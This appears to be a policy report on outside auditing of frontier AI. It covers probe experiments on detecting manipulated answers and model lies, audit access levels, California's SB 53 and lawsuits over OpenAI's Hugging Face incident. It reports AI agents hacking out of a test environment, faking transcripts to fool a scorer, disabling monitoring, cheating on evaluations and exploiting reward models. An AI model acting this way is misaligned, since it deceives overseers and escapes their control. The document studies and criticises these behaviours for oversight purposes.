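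| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Amount of data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access, mainly to one hidden layer |

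### Fairness gaps

A classifier in these experiments is a small program that makes a yes-or-no prediction. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers on artificial data and rewarded or penalised the gap during training, so that the models ranged from fair to very unfair. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these, tuned it on 242 and tested it on the other 253. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Giving the probe access to all three hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the network's calculation), rather than just the prediction, reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

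Queries matter so much here because averages over more queries are more precise. If an auditor simply subtracts one group's average from the other's, the standard error is up to 0.5 with two queries per group, which makes the estimate nearly useless, and at most 0.1 with 50 per group. Access to hidden layers adds little because the outputs already contain what the auditor wants to know.

The result for computing power is less convincing, because subtracting two averages takes almost no computing power. The probe needs many parameters because it has to learn this calculation from a long list of inputs and the distances between them. The list has 5,450 entries for 100 queries, and the smallest probes are only one neuron wide. The paper notes that other methods might do better with the same resources, so its scores are the minimum an auditor could achieve. For fairness gaps, a real auditor could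 probably manage with much less computing power than the experiment suggests.

### Manipulated answers

The second task concerns a developer who cheats by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. This could worry anyone who tests a model through the developer's interface.

Goyal and colleagues made the cheating hard to spot by choosing a substitute query that was similar to the real one but gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They trained 1,500 classifiers and tested the probe on models and queries that were not in its training data. With only the yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters the probe had, because a prediction alone doesn't show which input produced it.

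Averaged over all data and probe sizes, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which is far from a reliable detector. However, the average includes hopeless cases with a single query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

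An auditor also needs less access if the developer cheats carelessly. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

The figure of 100 queries understates how much data the probe was trained on. The training set had one honest and one manipulated response to each query from about 1,050 different models, or about 210,000 labelled examples in total. An auditor investigating one company would have far fewer.

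### Lies in language models

The third task is the closest to a real audit of a chatbot. It uses four models with public weights and between 24 and 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a public collection of labelled lies and honest replies.

In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one case, Llama was told to deceive and claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. A false reply counts as a lie only if the model normally gets that statement right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

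At the lowest level of access, the probe has only the text. The next level adds a summary of the probabilities the model gave to the words in its reply. Further levels add hidden layers one at a time, starting near the output. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
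| Text and word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.993 |

Giving the probe access to one hidden layer made a large difference, and adding the other five helped very little. Using 30 times as many transcripts also helped a good deal, but mostly when the probe had no access to a hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probe almost everywhere, so computing power was not what limited the results.

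### Replacing access with transcripts

A company that refuses to reveal hidden layers might offer more transcripts instead. Goyal and colleagues call resources that can replace each other fungible. Their results for individual models, in the table below, show when the exchange works. The target is the AUROC that the largest probe reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The last column shows how many transcripts the probe needed to match it using only text and word probabilities.

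| Model | Target with one hidden layer | Transcripts needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | about 1,000 (0.856) |
| Gemma | 0.930 | about 3,000 (0.932) |
| Llama | 0.936 | more than 3,000 (0.915 at 3,000) |
| Qwen | 0.983 | more than 3,000 (0.884 at 3,000) |

For Mistral, 900 extra transcripts improve a lie detector about as much as access to one hidden layer. A company and an auditor could reasonably agree to use the transcripts instead of the layer if both accepted a detector that ranks a lie and an honest reply in the correct order about 85% of the time. The transcripts can't replace the layer if they need a better detector, because with 3,000 transcripts the detector ranks the replies correctly 96.1% of the time with the layer and only 88.3% without it.

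The exchange also depends on word probabilities, which companies are often reluctant to share. With text alone, 3,000 Mistral transcripts reach 0.798, short of the target. For Qwen, no number of transcripts tested comes close. Auditors can't know in advance which kind of model they are auditing, so a rule based on Mistral could leave an auditor of Qwen with far too little access.

Charnock and colleagues had written in January that the different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, they expect a backdoor to be very hard to find from outputs, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. The manipulation task supports their view, since no number of bare predictions helped. But they also thought that deeper access could partly make up for a short deadline. The two papers are compatible if one resource can replace another only when both provide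 some of the same information.

### Unfamiliar lies

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all the data and access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose before asking a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, and the model lied by changing its usual answer. Extra access did not help the Llama probe detect these lies. It scored 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49, no better than guessing, with all the hidden layers.

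More access sometimes helped. When Qwen lied about whether it knew the answer to such a question, the score rose from 0.63 with text to 0.87 with full access. But more training transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 whenever the probe used hidden layers, probably because the probe learned details specific to the lies in its training set.

One of those details may be the instruction to lie. Goyal and colleagues kept it from the probe but included it when they ran each transcript through the model, and they acknowledge that the hidden layers could contain traces of it. If so, some of the benefit of hidden layers in the main test came from detecting an instruction that would be absent when a model deceives users without being told to.

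This is the biggest reason for caution about the lie-detection results, but there are others. The experiments simulate audits, and the classifiers in the first two tasks have fewer than 900 parameters each. The lie-detection probes also needed labelled examples, which a real auditor may not have. To label a reply as a lie, someone has to establish what the model believes, and a developer could make this difficult by refusing repeated access to the same version of the model.

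The study also leaves out documents, incident files and interviews with staff. According to the paper, its method could cover such records, but nobody has yet measured how much they improve an audit. The experiments therefore don't show what access an outsider needs to check whether a company followed its own safety policy.

### A test with human auditors

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an experiment with human auditors. The researchers taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The language model ended up doing whatever it believed a reward model would rate highly. Four teams who did not know this had to work out what was wrong with it.

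The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. Their methods included analysing the model's internals, giving it unusual prompts and searching the data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed.

This is useful evidence because the teams could form their own theories, which a probe cannot do. But only one team had restricted access. If all four teams had been equally likely to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that the single failure was that team's. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more. A developer who wanted to withhold weights could reasonably ask for the experiment to be repeated with one group of teams given only the data.

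Apollo Research argued in 2026 that evaluators need white-box access to models that can tell when they are being tested. The argument is strong in principle, because more tests without that access would not show whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. An evaluator with white-box access could look for an internal sign of that recognition, suppress it, and check whether the behaviour changes.

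The results on unfamiliar lies make this less certain to work in practice. A detector that performs well on staged examples of test recognition could fail on real ones, just as the lie detectors failed on unfamiliar lies. White-box access lets evaluators investigate the problem, but they would still need to validate their methods on several kinds of examples before trusting a reassuring result.

### What each level of access supports

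The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose differ in how much an evaluator can conclude:

- Black-box access with minimal information supports basic assurance. The evaluator will probably find only obvious weaknesses.
- Grey-box access with substantial information supports a more reliable estimate of what the model can do. The evaluator can also use the responses of the safety filters to attack them more precisely.
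- White-box access with comprehensive information probably gives the most accurate assessment. The evaluator can test the limits of the model's abilities and check the developer's claims against its full internal reports.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already provide the middle level without much risk. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a model with private weights. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, which covers the internals of models in training, partly changes that.

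Limited access to a model's activations is classed as grey-box. Access to one hidden layer would qualify, so the lie-detection results suggest that this middle level of access could provide most of the benefit for that task. The results don't show that it would be enough for finding backdoors or dangerous abilities.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, also published in January, grades the whole audit by how much confidence its conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

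| Level | Duration | Main access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some company information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs |
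| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

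METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AAL-1, because it relied on queries and on OpenAI's own statements. An auditor would need at least AAL-2 to confirm that a company followed its release procedure, because that requires evidence of how the company implemented its policies. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but the work covers only one subject, and OpenAI approves which employees Apollo can talk to.

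Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies with billions in revenue, so cost is a weak reason for a leading developer to refuse an audit.

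Feasibility is a better reason for the highest levels. In January, they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 impossible with existing technology. They estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 depends on tools that hardly exist yet, such as hardware that can prove what a data centre has been computing.

The levels would also help readers interpret a company's refusal to give access. If the company doesn't adequately justify the refusal, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. They also want a fair process for settling disagreements.

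### The security objection

Developers object, with reason, that deep access could expose their most valuable property. Charnock and colleagues accept that activations and gradients (signals used to adjust a model during training) could help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without refusal training to plan an attack. Evaluators who work with several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how between them. Supervising this access takes up the time of staff with relevant experience.

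These dangers are greatest if copies of the model leave the company. Most of the proposed safeguards therefore let evaluators use the model while the company keeps it, or give them results but not the model itself.

In the secure-room approach, the evaluator works at the developer's offices or on a monitored device that the developer supplies. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit could also divide the work so that no single evaluator learns everything. Secure rooms need no new technology and suit documents and interviews as well as models. However, the developer may be able to watch the tests and train later models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues argue that a secure environment should also prevent this, which is harder when the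 developer owns the building and the computers.

With **controlled remote queries**, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator requests particular activations or training runs through an interface. The developer can limit each account to what the task requires, close it after an agreed period, log every request and restrict how much each answer reveals. In the lie-detection experiments, the researchers averaged each hidden layer over the whole reply and compressed it from at least 5,120 numbers to 256. They did this to keep the probes small, but it could also reduce what a company has to disclose. With logistic regression, 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, compression lowered the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.023, depending on the model.

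This result is encouraging for a compromise, but compression does not protect information the way encryption does, and a competitor might still learn something from enough queries. The evaluator also has to trust that the answers come from the right model and input. In the manipulation task, the researchers assumed that the developer would return a complete set of genuine activations from another input. They did not test whether a developer could invent activations instead, which would be harder to do convincingly.

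Secure enclaves let an evaluator test a model while keeping both sides' data private. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the test questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs a program that both sides have approved and releases only the agreed results. This protects the model's weights and stops the developer from training on the questions. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January it had done so only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Enclaves also required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

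A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model had produced a particular answer to the evaluator's query, while keeping the weights secret. That would prevent the kind of cheating seen in the manipulation task. But Charnock and colleagues recognise that the method is still too inefficient for routine use on very large calculations. The proof alone would also not show that customers are using the same model.

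These methods address much of the objection to letting evaluators inspect a model, but they do not justify handing over its weights. Secure rooms and remote queries are practical now, and the lie-detection results suggest that even limited access to a model's internals can be valuable. A developer that refuses both kinds of access should have to explain which secret would still be at risk.

The most private methods also limit the evaluator, because an enclave releases only what both sides agreed to in advance. If METR had received only final scores from an enclave, it could have counted as successes many of the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

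## California's disclosure law and the audit duties of other American laws

The evaluators who worked with OpenAI and Anthropic all needed an invitation. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to disclose some information. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and its supporters called it a critical first step. The law gives outside researchers published commitments they can hold a company to, but no right to evaluation data.

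### What developers must publish

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

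SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, responds when a model reaches one, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using models internally. The framework addresses catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

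The company must also comply with its framework. Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own safety policy mostly risked criticism, but now it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, the company writes the framework itself, so it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

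When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. OpenAI's account of its tacit-knowledge test for GPT-6 Astra would probably meet this requirement, even though it omitted the number of runs. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that.

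Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the removed information for five years. METR checked the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage reports before publication, but the law does not require any such outside check. The five-year rule covers only the removed information, so it does not require a company to keep the transcripts behind a published result.

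SB 53 produces several other records that the public cannot read.

| Record | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | The text, with any redactions |
| Transparency report | Everyone | The text, with any redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 |
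| Employee's report to the state | Attorney general | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 |

The records in the last three rows are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with an ordinary request. The exemption matters most for models a company uses only internally. Neither internal use nor giving a model to an outside evaluator counts as deployment, so OpenAI owed the public no transparency report on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

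### Why the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

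Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. There are four ways to meet the definition:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result. Nobody reported an injury from the attack.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Nothing reported about the attack came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
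- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again without a reported injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The deception clause comes closest. Goyal and colleagues summarise the law as covering behaviour outside an evaluation, but the text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but some of the agents also faked parts of their own transcripts to fool a scorer. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply to the faked transcripts. OpenAI could reply that deceiving a scorer that did not exist had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and SB 53 does not define "materially".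 In practice the developer makes this judgement first, using records that nobody else has.

Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report the attack, the public would not have seen the report. OpenAI announced the attack voluntarily on July 21. The first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will cover only incidents that somebody reported and the office reviewed, so it may omit the attack, which was the best-known loss of control in 2026.

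### Employees who disclose

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a danger or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person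 who reported a concern monthly updates, and normally share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

SB 53's special whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place.

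SB 53 also limits who can receive a report. An employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. Outside evaluators, academics and journalists are not on the list. Two of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators, and SB 53 would not obviously protect that contact even if they are right. The attorney general may pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. A researcher would normally learn the report's contents only if it led to a public case.

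Adding accredited evaluators to the list would help, especially now that some of them work inside the companies. Developers could object that an evaluator, unlike a state official, might later work for a competitor. A rule that protected disclosures only to evaluators already bound by confidentiality would meet most of that objection.

### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group tested the duty to comply with a published framework within weeks of its taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Fortune (2026) reported. The argument had four steps:

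1. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. They are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities.
2. GPT-5.3-Codex triggered the high-risk threshold for cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before it released the model.
4. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its framework, so the release broke the law.

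OpenAI rejected the first step, telling Fortune that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human help. On this reading, high cyber risk alone would not require them.

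The reply may be correct, but outsiders might not be able to tell whether the framework always had this condition or OpenAI added it in order to release the model. If the condition was always there, the safety report only clarified it. If OpenAI added it, the company arguably made a material modification, and SB 53 would have required it to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days.

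SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If OpenAI honestly misread its ambiguous framework, the exemption might therefore excuse its claim to have complied. The exemption does not mention the separate duty to comply, so it might not excuse a failure to install safeguards that the framework required.

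| Question | What published text can show | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the framework require? | The wording, and OpenAI's admission that it is ambiguous | Drafts and earlier decisions that show how staff had applied it |
| Was the condition new? | When OpenAI first published it | Internal messages about the rule from before the release |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI's summary of its tests | Transcripts, scoring rules and the dated threshold decision |
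| Were the safeguards missing? | That OpenAI did not describe them | Deployment settings and monitoring logs |

Public documents gave The Midas Project enough evidence to call for an explanation from OpenAI, but not enough to prove that the safeguards were absent, because a company may have a safeguard without describing it. *Fortune* reported only that the safeguards did not appear to be in place.

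It also could not take the claim to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. No ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. The dispute still had some value, since OpenAI had to explain its interpretation in public and would find it awkward to adopt a looser one later. A more useful remedy would be for developers to write their safeguard rules as explicit conditions, so that outsiders could tell from the published test results which safeguards were required.

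### California's suit against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, went to court after the Hugging Face attack. Other states had already become involved. On August 4, 2026, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand answers, though their letter could not compel the company to give them. The letter, published under the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* put the coalition at 15 states.

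California opened a formal investigation that month. At the end of September it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 it sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

In the suit, the state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, by misleading customers and the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. The state also sues under public nuisance, a much older doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

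Neither of these laws requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so they avoid the main difficulty with SB 53. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could reach a very different count, for instance by counting the customers misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, changing its practices and surrendering profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

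#### The alleged 80 incidents

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the office that it had lost control of its AI agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

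The number came from OpenAI, so it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's exaggeration. But it is the state's account of what the company said, and International Business Times UK cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number's meaning depends on what counted as losing control. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden website and one that broke into another company might each count once. The total number of test runs is also unknown, so the figure cannot be converted to a rate or compared with another developer's.

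The state appears to have obtained little else from OpenAI. It alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Much of the rest of the case comes from OpenAI's publications. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited, for example, the company's October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

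If the state's description is accurate, the three investigators OpenAI invited in July saw far more than the attorney general could obtain with a subpoena. They received about 1,300 transcripts, though on OpenAI's terms. A company can dispute a subpoena's scope, and enforcement may take months. The lawsuit also lets the state seek evidence through discovery, but researchers will benefit only from what becomes public in court.

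#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major developer has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem since the attack, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to, contradicting the state's claim that the company had stonewalled it. OpenAI did not address the figure of 80 in the statements that news organisations quoted.

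Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, in which their systems broke into places they should not have, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. These incidents help OpenAI against the claim that its precautions were unusually poor, but less against the claim that it misled people, which depends on what OpenAI said and what it knew at the time.

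No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The state wrote them "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims it has not yet had to prove. Its case would become much stronger if OpenAI's internal records show that staff had raised specific doubts about the isolated environment while the company was publicly describing it as secure. The case would become weaker if the records show that OpenAI had tested the environment properly and missed an unknown flaw, although OpenAI would still need to explain its staff's decision on June 27 to let suspicious agents continue.

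Using a company's own reports against it may lead other developers' lawyers to conclude that publishing less is safer. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting courts treat prompt and complete disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape liability for a dangerous practice by publishing a description of it.

#### A suit by advocacy groups

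Four days before California filed its suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than damages. It cites incidents at several developers, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

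Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law may give civil society another way to challenge violations. Private plaintiffs can use it to challenge practices that violate other laws, and SB 53 states that it does not limit existing rights or remedies. But plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, which may help advocacy groups. The companies are likely to contest whether plaintiffs meet the requirement early in the case, since a dismissal at that stage would prevent discovery.

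### Who would audit the developers

SB 53 makes large developers describe their approach to outside assessment but does not require an audit. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required an annual audit. Other American laws and bills go further in some respects. The two California bills appear below in their 2025 versions.

| Measure | Audit duty | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who reads the report | What the public or researchers get |
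|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Voluntary certification | The developer, from bodies approved by the attorney general | Depends on the certifying body's approved plan | The certifying body; the state gets a yearly overview | No right to individual audit files |
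| California AB 1405 (bill) | None of its own; registers AI auditors | The audited company, from the register | Depends on the law requiring the audit | The audited company | The register, not the reports |
| New York RAISE Act | None | No auditor | No audit access | No audit report | The developer's published safety policy |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill) | Proposed for frontier developers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

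The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, includes "Independent Evaluation" in its full name. Goyal and colleagues cite it as a proposal for audit requirements at frontier AI companies. As with the Illinois measure, the word "independent" does not show how much access an auditor would get, because an auditor with no financial stake in a developer can still see only what the developer chooses.

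New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53 than to an audit law. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline helps officials respond but gives outsiders no more evidence.

#### Choosing the auditor

Companies want a say in who audits them because they worry, as they do with embedded evaluators, that their secrets could reach a competitor. Critics object that an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a paid auditor would presumably feel more pressure than an unpaid one such as METR.

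SB 813 tried to solve this by having the attorney general approve the certifying bodies, with the power to withdraw approval. In return for certification, the 2025 version gave developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Supporters saw the protection as an incentive to accept stricter scrutiny than the state could carry out itself. But certifying bodies would compete for customers, and an injured person could find it harder to win in court because a private body had approved the model. The protection would be easier to defend if developers lost it whenever they withheld relevant evidence from the certifier.

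AB 1405 is more modest. It would create a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would make bad auditors easier to spot. Registration would not show whether an auditor was good at testing models.

#### Access and publication

Developers resist broad access mainly to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues want audit rules to specify model access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Their experiments support this, because the most useful resource differed between kinds of audit. A law that promised only "access to the model" could leave some auditors without what they needed. If auditors had to find out whether a company followed its own policy, the law would also need to give them access to records and staff.

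Publication requirements also face a constitutional objection. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bahrad Sokhansanj explains that, according to the company, the law forces it to disclose trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels speech, in violation of the First. He thinks developers may use the same arguments against future transparency laws, although OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries and have not sued. SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade secret argument because it lets companies redact trade secrets. A law that sent full audit reports to a regulator and a summary to the public would have a similar defence.

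A regulator can act on a confidential report, but researchers could not check the auditor's methods. A public summary that named the models tested, the access refused and the number of runs would address part of this problem without revealing much that a competitor could use.

New York City's experience suggests that lawmakers should also decide who determines whether an audit is due. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits and publish a summary. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders couldn't tell, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. Frontier developers are few and well known, so a missing audit would be easier to notice if the law bases the audit duty on facts that outsiders can check.

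## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator much of the evidence that California's SB 53 lets developers withhold. Its strictest duties apply to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market a year before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

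Article 55 of the Act requires developers to test these models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it gives few details. Independent experts appointed by the Commission supplied the details in a code of practice in July 2025. Following the code is voluntary (experts' statement, Future of Life Institute website). OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance with the Act in another way. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

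### From a developer's test to the public summary

Suppose a developer that has signed the code runs a test like OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test for GPT-6 Astra. Under the code, it would do the following:

1. It runs the test before release, under Article 55(1)(a) of the Act and Measure 3.2 of the code. Appendix 3.2 asks for elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match what a malicious user could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A model that refuses about a quarter of the questions, as Astra apparently did, makes this harder to show.
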